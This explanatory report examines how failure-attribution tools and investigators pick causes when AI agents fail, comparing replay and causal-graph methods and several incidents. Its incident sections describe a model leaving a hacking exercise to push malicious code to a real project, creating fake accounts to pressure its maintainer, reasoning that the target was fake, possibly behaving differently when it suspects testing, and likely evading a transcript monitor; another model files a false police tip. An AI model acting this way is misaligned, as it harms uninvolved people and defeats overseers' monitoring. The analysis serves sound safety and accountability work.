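Developers of AI agents increasingly use software to assign fault when a run fails. The software reads the run's log, which lists the agents' messages and actions in order, and identifies the agent or step at fault. It can only select from the candidates its builders thought of, so they have decided part of the answer before any run fails.

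Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the task that most of these tools still attempt. They call an action a decisive error if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. The tool must name the earliest decisive error and the agent that made it. This is the but-for test with an added rule for choosing among the causes that pass it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still uses the earliest step.

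The database deletion has five but-for causes, but only an agent's action can be a decisive error. The right answer is therefore the step at which the agent acted without asking. The user's vague request came earlier, and a clearer one would have saved the data, but the definition treats the request as the task, not as a step. The production access and the missing gate are not steps either, so the definition rules out blaming the user or the deployer before the tool reads any of the log.

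### How accurate are the tools?

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, to test such tools. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The first methods asked a language model to read the log, and the best of them named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts many times in a run, so a tool can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

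Newer tools do much better. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts each log into a graph of which steps depended on which. On the Who&When data, its tool finds 76.8% of the agents and 52.0% of the steps in runs from automatically generated systems, and 77.6% and 29.3% in the longer runs from hand-built systems. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher step accuracy on both sets, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps overall. *BLADE* (2026) averages 66.8% for agents and 57.6% for steps over five sets of logs. But a language model that read everything at once already found 52.0% of the steps on the same five sets, so some of the progress since 2025 probably comes from stronger models or easier logs.

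A high score may also reflect how people wrote the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, matched the labels in 67% to 96% of cases. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. No step had made failure unavoidable, so the labels followed a convention of placing the error where the agent gave up. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did hardly better than chance. Several published tools still clearly beat such rules on other data, so the labels do not fully explain their scores.

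### Rerunning one step

To test whether a step caused a failure, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the situation just before that step, has the same AI model generate the step again, and continues the run to the end. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, the tool repeats this many times and measures how much less often the run fails.

Rerunning an early step also reruns every later step, which may go right this time, so a harmless early step can seem to matter a great deal. Shah solves this by naming the latest step at which rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference to whether the run succeeds.

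Shah checked the method on artificial runs with a known cause. When the middle of three steps decided the outcome, the method identified it. When a failure needed two steps to go wrong together, a second method based on the Shapley value gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, compared with a true figure of 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work, but a real failure has no known cause to check the result against. Shah also excludes tools with real side effects, so the firm would have to rerun its deletion on a copy of the database.

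A rerun draws a new decision from the same AI model, which makes a consistent fault hard to detect. If the model acts without asking on six in ten unclear requests, many reruns will go better than the original and the tool can find the step. If it never asks, every rerun repeats the mistake, so the measured difference is zero and the tool does not flag the step. Shah's software also lets a user force a different action or swap in another AI model, and either change could expose the fault, but only if the user thinks to try it.

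Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Who Broke the System?* that replay can give unstable verdicts, because changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and the way agents coordinate. Shah reports a confidence interval with every effect, which at least shows how much the reruns vary. The intervals do not help with overdetermination, where a method that changes one step at a time finds no cause.

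### Earliest or latest?

Suppose the firm had split its agent into a planner, which reads the request and chooses a database, and an operator, which carries out the plan. In reruns, the planner has a 50% chance of asking the user which database to delete, and the operator has a 30% chance of refusing to delete live records.

| Step in the log | Agent | Data lost when we rerun from here |
|---|---|---|
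| 1. Lists the firm's databases | Planner | 35% |
| 2. Chooses the customer records without asking | Planner | 35% |
| 3. Issues the deletion | Operator | 70% |
| 4. Reports that the job is done | Operator | 100% |

Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the planner is at fault, because step 2 is the earliest action whose correction would have saved the data. Under Shah's rule, the operator is at fault, because step 3 is the latest step at which rerunning still helps.

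Even "earliest" can mean two things. When Naagarajan and Streif replay a run, they look for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. Choosing a database does not change it, so their rule also picks the deletion at step 3.

If the operator obeyed every instruction, rerunning step 3 would never save the data, and Shah's rule would move the fault back to the planner. Oddly, an operator that refuses some dangerous commands can therefore be at fault for the one it let through, while an operator that refuses none is not. If the planner and operator came from different suppliers, the operator's supplier would be worse off for having made it more careful.

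Real logs raise the same problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a run that failed because its answer did not meet a condition about a five-minute walk. The Orchestrator agent had passed on instructions at step 14, and the WebSurfer agent had searched at step 16 without respecting the condition. They consider it unclear whether the Orchestrator omitted something or the WebSurfer was careless. If correcting either step alone would have prevented the failure, blame falls on the Orchestrator under the earliest rule, but on the WebSurfer under a rule that picks the latest such step.

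### Messages that nobody sent

*AUDITA* uses a stricter record. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, so nobody can later add a forged message without detection. The causal model has a yes-or-no variable for each verified message and for each message that a party had a duty to send but did not, such as a supervisor's order to halt.

The tool first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then applies Halpern's modified definition to the rest, gives each party a degree of responsibility, and reruns the system to confirm every cause it reports. Finally, it checks whether each party broke a duty registered in advance, and reports this separately from the finding on causation.

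One test used a group of agents solving maths problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. The researchers planted faults and measured how far each method's scores were from the true degrees of responsibility.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time, as in Causal Agent Replay | 0.408 |
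| *AUDITA* without its check on duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| *AUDITA* with its check on duties, but without the correct answers | 0.159 |

A second test used invented robot accidents whose structures came from 42 public accident records. The tool recovered the true scores exactly, including one half each when two commands were each sufficient to cause the accident. It also named nobody in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Language models named somebody every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer. This is a serious defect, because a firm that relied on a language model would blame somebody even when nobody was at fault.

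The exact scores show only that the software computes its theory of causes and duties correctly, not that the theory is right, because the "true" degrees of responsibility come from the same theory. The duties matter most. Without them, the tool did no better on the maths problems than changing one step at a time. When the researchers changed only the standard of duty and left every causal fact alone, the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the list of duties has a large say in who is found culpable.

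Still, a good reason to keep duties separate from causes is that a malicious agent could make an innocent one a cause of harm. It could follow the policy "delete the records if the planner has sent a message, and otherwise behave", which would make an innocent planner a but-for cause of the loss. In 600 incidents built on this idea and a related one, the innocent party received the maximum score for causal involvement but was never found culpable, because it had broken no duty.

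Including missing messages also changes how the older data look. In 58.7% of the Who&When runs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label names somebody else. The earliest-action rule cannot count that silence. But the tool can only detect influence that appears in its record. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. At the firm, a manager's phone call to the engineer would be missed in the same way.

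### Judging a counterfactual without running it

Firms often keep only a log and can't rerun the system that produced it, so many tools ask a language model to judge what would have happened. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of *AUDITA* named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than language models that just read the log.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) does this in stages. A language model first lists everything in the log that looks slightly wrong. It then draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient to cause the later one. Finally, it uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

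Next the tool checks the steps around that proposal. A language model writes a corrected version of the whole run. For each step, the tool joins the corrected run up to that point to the rest of the original run, predicts the outcome, and compares it with the correct answer. The tool credits each step according to how much closer its correction brings the predicted outcome to that answer.

With the best AI model for each set, DCFA found the labelled step in 53.2% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 24.1% of those from hand-built ones. Averaged over six AI models, it found the step in 44.8% and 20.7% of runs, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the strongest rival that Wang and colleagues tested. These gains are real, but they measure agreement with the labels, and nobody ran the corrected steps to see whether they would have worked. The joined-up run is also artificial, because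 the agents after the correction still behave as if they had received the uncorrected messages.

In one of these logs, three agents had to find the missing character in a piece of code. The WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the Orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and the Assistant made up a solution at step 12. DCFA rated correcting step 8 or step 9 as helpful but not enough, and correcting step 12 as most helpful, so it attributed the failure to the Assistant. When no single correction fully repairs the run, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the one whose correction helps most, rather than the earliest one. Choosing the first step whose correction would have helped at all would have put the blame on the WebSurfer.

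### When the experts disagree

All these accuracy figures are calculated as if each log had one right answer. The people who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined the dataset and found that some logs contain several attempts at a task using different strategies, so more than one step can be defended as the point of failure.

Other datasets show similar disagreement. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They then discussed the uncertain cases until every label was unanimous.

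*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these disagreements are legitimate. Three experts marked every step they considered a failure in 289 logs and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. The researchers keep all the answers and rank each step by the share of experts who marked it. They also found that language models, when asked several times, recover many of the experts' different answers, and they attribute the models' earlier poor scores to benchmarks that accept only one answer.

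Some disagreement must still be error, since the logs are long and tedious to read. But in the web-search example, as in the earlier dispute over normality, the experts seem to be comparing what happened with different ideas of what should have happened. In the firm's log, an expert who thinks planners should always ask would pick step 2, while one who thinks planners may guess as long as operators check would pick step 3. If they talk until they agree, the dataset will contain one label, and a tool trained on it will learn whichever view of the agents' duties prevailed.

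### Can the developer or the deployer appear?

The three tools differ in what they can name.

| Tool | What it may name as a cause | What it treats as background | How it divides a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay (Shah) | An agent's decision | The AI model, its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools | One step for each action and its result |
| *AUDITA* | A signed message, or a required message that nobody sent | The AI models, the list of duties and anything off the record | One variable for each message or missing message |
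| DCFA (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | An entry in the log | The task, the AI models and anything the log omits | One step for each agent's turn |

A system prompt gives an AI model standing instructions before the user's request. Suppose the deployer's system prompt had told the agent never to bother users with questions. Causal Agent Replay would restore that instruction before every rerun, so the loss would look like the agent's own decision. Someone could edit the earlier messages or replace a tool's result to test the effect, but Causal Agent Replay's ranking of steps doesn't include such changes. DCFA can attribute a failure to a software tool only if the log lists the tool as a participant.

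*AUDITA* can name more parties because software tools and human supervisors can also sign messages. It could name the deployer for the missing gate if the firm had enrolled the deployer as a party and registered a duty to install one. The paper presents the tool as a way to settle disputes among the machine vendor, the algorithm provider, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator. But a vendor that sends no messages and has no registered duty has no variable in the model.

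*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) explains crashes of a simulated self-driving car by finding the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash. Only obstacles are candidate causes, and the neural network that steers the car is held fixed. This choice rules out the explanation that the network steered badly. That is reasonable if engineers want to know which scenes the car handles badly, but it would be absurd to treat the result as a finding about who was responsible for a crash.

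The same defence works for most log-reading tools. A developer debugging its own agents wants to know which step to repair, and gains little from learning that the user could have written more clearly. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic aid, not a mechanism for accountability. A problem arises when a deployer sends the tool's result to a customer as an account of who caused the loss.

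### Making training the variable

A different kind of tool looks for causes in the AI model's development. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model would have behaved if one stage of its training had not happened. The stage might be the initial training on general data or a later round of fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use. Retraining without each stage would be expensive, so they estimate its effect from a record of the original training.

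They checked the estimates by retraining small and medium-sized models with a stage left out. The estimates correlated with the results at 0.55 to 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of faces, and at 0.86 to 0.98 for one that detected toxic comments. They then divided the second model's training into ten stages and found the three that did most to make it respond to mentions of groups such as races or religions. Retraining without those three weakened this response. The method is least reliable for early stages, because errors in the estimate can grow with every later update. Nobody has yet shown that it works for the largest models.

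For the deleted database, an investigator could use this method to ask which training stage taught the AI model to act on unclear requests without checking first. Every possible answer is part of the developer's work, so this is another way that the choice of candidates clears the user and the deployer. The developer's own teams might also argue about how to divide the training into stages. Zhang, Du and colleagues say that the choice of stage determines how fine-grained the question is, and that a stage could be as small as a single update. If two teams had each run a round of fine-tuning that was enough on its own to teach the habit, neither team would seem responsible unless someone merged the two rounds into one stage.

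The method also considers a rather extreme alternative, which is skipping a whole round of fine-tuning. A developer would seldom have done that, but it might well have used better examples. A round that made the AI model safer overall could still contain the examples that taught it not to ask, and the round's total effect would not reveal them.

Even a firm that used both kinds of tool could miss the gate, because the developer's training record ends before the deployer sets up the agent and the agent's log begins after that setup.

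## How have investigators chosen the causes of real AI incidents?

Investigators can connect the developer's records to the agent's log by asking who set the system up and why. They still have to decide which factors to vary and which to take as given. These choices are easiest to see when several parties have explained the same event.

### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody accepted it, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

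UK AISI and Anthropic agree about the set-up and about how much happened, though they count it differently. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two exercises. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), those actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, and Mythos 5 took all but two of the actions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking the others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 attempts by Mythos 5. The figures are compatible, but the rate is 8% of attempts for all the models together and 21% for Mythos 5 alone.

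An investigator could list at least five conditions as causes. Mythos 5 acted against an outsider. AISI had given it internet access and had switched off the cyber classifiers, programs that screen a model's work for hacking. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and that it had not told the models not to manipulate people, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

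Internet access is a but-for cause because Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without it. The other four conditions are harder to judge without an experiment.

### What the replays changed

AISI ran such experiments in the following months. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) presents them as a study of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in the full paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

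On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let a model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Each edit is an intervention, and everything the researchers did not change is background.

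| Variable | Treatment in the replays |
|---|---|
| AI model | Changed: Mythos 5 and nine others |
| Statements that the maintainer and the internet were real | Changed: from none to 16 |
| Instruction not to attack | Added in one experiment |
| Misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" | Replaced with neutral ones every time |
| Everything the model had done so far | Fixed |
| Live internet access | Absent every time, though the task looked as if it had access |
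| Cyber classifiers | Off every time |

The statements about reality in the summary changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

In these runs, the researchers had already removed the false description of a real person as part of the exercise from the model's notes, but the attack continued. By the but-for test, the wording of the notes therefore did not cause the attack to continue, which counts heavily against using it to excuse the model.

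The runs' implications are less clear for the model's own conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, because the researchers could change only the evidence for it. Mythos 5 often reached that conclusion anyway, using poor arguments. One was that the system clock showed 2026, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, and every one they found favoured the view that the target was fake. They infer a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. If they are right, "it thought the target was fake" is a poor explanation of the attack, because the push to finish the task produced both the belief and the attack.

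The explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find it concerning that the model continued at all. But the instruction stopped the attack in the other 22 runs, whereas 16 statements of fact had stopped it in none. This is evidence that a missing instruction can be a cause, and AISI decided to leave the instruction out in July. The 3-in-25 rate can't be applied directly to what happened in July, because AISI would normally have put such an instruction in the original task, and nobody has published a replay that starts from that task.

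### Swapping the model

Other models took over Mythos 5's half-finished work in the same way. Across all ten models and every number of added statements, the models continued the attack or prepared for it in 42% of runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so frequently, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

Whether the choice of Mythos 5 counts as a cause therefore depends on which models it is compared with. Opus 5.5 would have stopped, but the attack might well have continued with GPT-5.6 Sol. "This model version" therefore looks like too narrow a description of the fault.

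A second experiment used 100 invented exercises, in which the models started from a record of failed attempts. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party.

| AI model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
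| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but they would probably not behave alike if the obstacles were smaller. GPT-5.5's zero holds only while the difficulty of the attack stays fixed. (The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, since in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated.)

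The accounts disagree about one factual question: why Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that training explains the improvement, because the newer models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

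Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like changing a patient's total cholesterol, because it changes both the model's dispositions and its suspicions of being tested. A realistic test that the newer models did not recognise as a test would do much to settle the matter, but such tests are becoming difficult to build.

### What the replays took as given

The replays cannot show how much AISI's decisions contributed, because those decisions stayed the same throughout. Classifiers were off in every run, so the replays give no estimate of how often they would have intervened. Every replay of the incident also began after Mythos 5 had chosen its target, so the replays test whether a model stops but provide little evidence about why it started.

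That matters most for the misconfigured tasks. Some of the arguments the researchers classed as invalid ran roughly as follows: an exercise must have a solution, every legitimate route is blocked, so this route must be the intended one. The researchers are right that this is circular as evidence about the maintainer. But most people would accept the first premise, and it was false in July because of AISI's mistake. A replay with a solvable task might have gone differently.

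However, Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some instances an agent went straight to the harmful route even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended. In those cases, the lack of a solution can't have been a necessary cause of the agent's behavior.

Both organisations disclosed their part. AISI stated in August that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour", to some degree, and has since tightened its testing. Anthropic examined its model's conduct at length and called it "a severe form of dishonesty". But the evidence is uneven. AISI's researchers ran thousands of simulations that varied the model or what it read, and the published work contains nothing comparable for the classifiers or the faulty tasks. Anyone who judges the causes by experimental evidence will find the model's share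 well documented and AISI's share supported only by a few sentences of admission.

Järviniemi and colleagues also treated the developer's training as a background condition. They suspect that it rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They had no access to the training process, so they could not test this, though Anthropic could.

Adding a safeguard would not necessarily have changed the outcome either. AISI's paper cites an analysis of one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which a program that monitors transcripts would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The variable "monitored or not" has the same defect as "reviewed or not", because the outcome depends on what the monitor would have noticed.

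### Was internet access normal?

Anthropic notes that internet access was standard for AISI's cyber tests in July but no longer is. If normality is ranked by what AISI usually did at the time, a test without access would have been less normal than what happened, so the access would not count as a cause. Under the standard AISI adopted afterwards, the access was abnormal and belongs near the top of the list of causes. AISI changed its standard partly because of the incident, so using the new one to assign blame for July would be unfair unless a careful tester should already have known not to allow access.

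*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four earlier evaluations in which Claude models got into real third-party systems. The outside partner that built the evaluations had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

That access was a fault by any norm. The partner had also told the model something false, whereas Mythos 5 at AISI came up with the falsehood itself. An investigator who recorded both kinds of incident as "the model believed that its target was simulated" would leave out this difference, and with it most of the case against the partner.

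### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed a less serious group of incidents, some on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal and sorted them into four categories, each described by what Claude did, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data.

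One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. As Fortune reported that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 had used the department's website on unsolved murders to submit a false tip in July. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives.

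Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so it changed a different variable from the one it had named as the problem. That was reasonable, because if a website is harmed only when Claude both misbehaves and has live access, removing either prevents the harm. A company can also cut off access in a day, while retraining takes longer and may not work.

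The remedy makes later evidence harder to interpret. With access suspended, evaluations cannot affect real websites however Claude behaves, so months without incidents would not show that its conduct had improved. The suspension also applies only to evaluations, but Anthropic had reported cases from internal use as well.

The police complained instead about the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, two days before publishing its account.

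The two-month delay before the police knew is a different outcome from the false tip, with its own causes. The candidate causes of the tip are Claude's behaviour, its live internet access and whatever task it was doing. The candidate causes of the delay are how Anthropic searched its records and how quickly it passed on what it found. Suspending internet access addresses neither of these. The police and Anthropic could agree on every date and still give different causes, because one could be explaining the tip and the other the delay.

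A single variable for the delay would also be too coarse. Anthropic needs better monitoring if it took most of the two months to notice the tip, but a rule about whom to tell and when if it noticed early. Detection can fail, as it did in Anthropic's search for more serious incidents, which first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case "of similar or worse severity" compared with the break-ins. A false tip could easily fall below that threshold.

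Whether the impact was "minimal" also depends on how the spam filter is treated. The tip and the delay were harmless if the filter is part of the background, but if it is a variable that could have failed, detectives might have spent two months on a lead that Anthropic could have withdrawn. The police have good reason to treat the filter as a variable, because the next false tip may get past it.

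### Whose AI was new in the Binance theft?

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, which The Jerusalem Post published that November, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element in the hack was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance and not to the attackers. He said the other steps needed no AI.

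Segal's claim and the FBI's do not conflict. The FBI named the people who committed the theft, while Segal was in effect asking how it differed from earlier ones. In Mackie's terms, the causal field for that question is the set of thefts from companies like Binance. Deception is common in those thefts, so it cannot be what set this one apart, but the AI tool can. Segal's answer is useful to other exchanges, which can do more about their own tools than about North Korea.

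But what is new about an event need not be what made it happen. If the interviews were necessary for the theft, they were as much a but-for cause as the tool was, even though the method was familiar. The tool's novelty also doesn't show that the theft depended on it. Attackers who had prepared for months might have had another way in, and the tool would then be a preempting cause, like Suzy's throw. Whether they had another way in is the only question of fact on which the parties would disagree, and Binance's investigators are better placed than outside commentators to answer it.

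### The Tempe crash

The longest record of such choices concerns a much older system, Uber's own self-driving software. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running the software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019. It said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. It also listed contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors separately considered criminal charges.

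| Condition | Safety board | Prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Operator was not watching the road | Probable cause | Charged her with negligent homicide |
| Uber assessed risks poorly and supervised its operators badly | Contributing factor | Found no basis for criminal liability |
| Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk | Contributing factor | No charge |
| Arizona's transport department oversaw testing too loosely | Contributing factor | No charge |
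| The software never identified a pedestrian | In the findings, but not in the statement of cause | No charge |

Uber's software detected something 5.6 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, but it kept changing its classification, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

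The disabled braking is therefore a strong candidate for a cause under a but-for test. The board's statement of cause covers it only indirectly, through Uber's poor assessment of risks. This is understandable, because everybody expected experimental software to make mistakes and the operator was there for that reason, so only the operator's lapse looked abnormal. But this choice favours the company, because it treats the product's defects as background to an employee's failure.

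Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, described the collision as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. The board addressed its recommendations to Uber and to federal and state authorities, among others, but not to the operator. As with Anthropic's suspension of internet access, the remedies addressed conditions other than the one listed first. The contributing factors are therefore more useful than the probable cause for preventing another crash, though a reader looking for someone to blame would probably stop at the probable cause.

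The prosecutors had fewer candidates from the start, since they could charge a person or a company but not software. A county attorney from outside the area took the case because the local office had a conflict of interest. In March 2019, eight months before the board published its findings on Uber's safety culture, the county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. That left the operator as the only serious candidate, and a grand jury indicted her in 2020.

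The board and the prosecutors differed mostly in their choice of variables. Both could accept that Uber supervised its operators badly, and the board never had to decide whether that was a crime. The prosecution and the defence, however, disagreed partly about facts. Police concluded the operator had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device.

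The dispute over what the driver was looking at affects which causes to list. If she was watching a show, her inattention can be treated as her own choice. If she was reading messages that her job required her to read, Uber's instructions contributed to her inattention, and a model that starts with her looking down omits them. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars some months earlier, which makes it even harder to treat the company's arrangements as background.

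No court resolved these causal questions. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death, whereas endangerment requires only that she recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. The plea changed the outcome variable from death to that risk, so the only criminal conviction from the crash includes no finding about who or what caused Elaine Herzberg's death.

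## How do courts and liability rules fix the variables?

A plea bargain can leave the cause of a death undecided, as it did in Tempe, but a civil court has to decide the cause before it orders one party to compensate another. Judges use doctrines much older than causal models, and several of these fix a choice that Halpern's definition leaves to the modeller.

American courts usually divide causation into factual and legal causation. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington explained in *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc* (2023) that factual causation is the but-for test, while legal causation is a policy question about how far the consequences of an act should extend. Factual causation also involves choices, though this division makes them easy to miss.

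### Four doctrines

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant breached a duty, and that breach determines the alternative used in the but-for test. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that the court replaces the defendant's act with lawful conduct, since merely imagining the act away is not enough. Schaffer adds that the court replaces the harm with an outcome in which the claimant fared better. If a driver hits a cyclist at 60 in a 40 zone, the court asks what would have happened at 40, not what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, accordingly treats the question of what counts as a cause in fact as partly legal.

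The breach must also have made a difference to the outcome. A deployer that runs an agent without a gate for a year without any loss is not liable, because, in the words of Open Casebook's *Causation*, there is no tort of "attempted negligence". The rule leaves some discretion when there was more than one lawful way to act. If a judge finds that the deployer should have had a person check deletions, someone still has to decide how careful that check had to be, because a careful look would have saved the customer records and a glance would not have.

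Proximate cause limits how far back the causal model goes. The founding of the firm is a but-for cause of the lost database, but a court stops long before that, often by asking whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct, and treats anything earlier as background. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a finding about causation or a judgment about responsibility. William Prosser and W. Page Keeton thought "responsible cause" would be a better name for it, as Knobe and Shapiro note in *Proximate Cause Explained*. Knobe and Shapiro look for a middle position in experiments on ordinary causal judgment, like the one in which people blamed the professor for the missing pen. If the everyday idea of a cause already depends on norms, a judge can apply it sincerely and still reach a verdict that depends on those norms.

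A superseding cause is a later event that relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability, in effect moving their acts into the background. Hart and Honoré held that the search for a cause stops at a free, deliberate and informed human act intended to bring about the harm, or at an abnormal coincidence. If a thief had hijacked the agent to hurt the firm, they would have treated the missing gate as background. In the original story, nobody intended the loss and the deletion command was not a human act, so their principle about free human acts doesn't clear anyone. Many courts are stricter with the earlier party than Hart and Honoré were, and hold a defendant liable if its job was to guard against what intervened.

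Courts first used the "substantial factor" test to handle overdetermination. When two fires merged and either alone would have burned the house down, courts asked whether each was a substantial factor, so that neither fire-setter escaped liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, reaches the same result without the phrase. Under its rule, each act is a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Two suppliers whose agents delete the records at the same moment would therefore both be causes, and neither could clear itself by treating the other's command as given. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition also makes each supplier a cause, but their modified definition does not.

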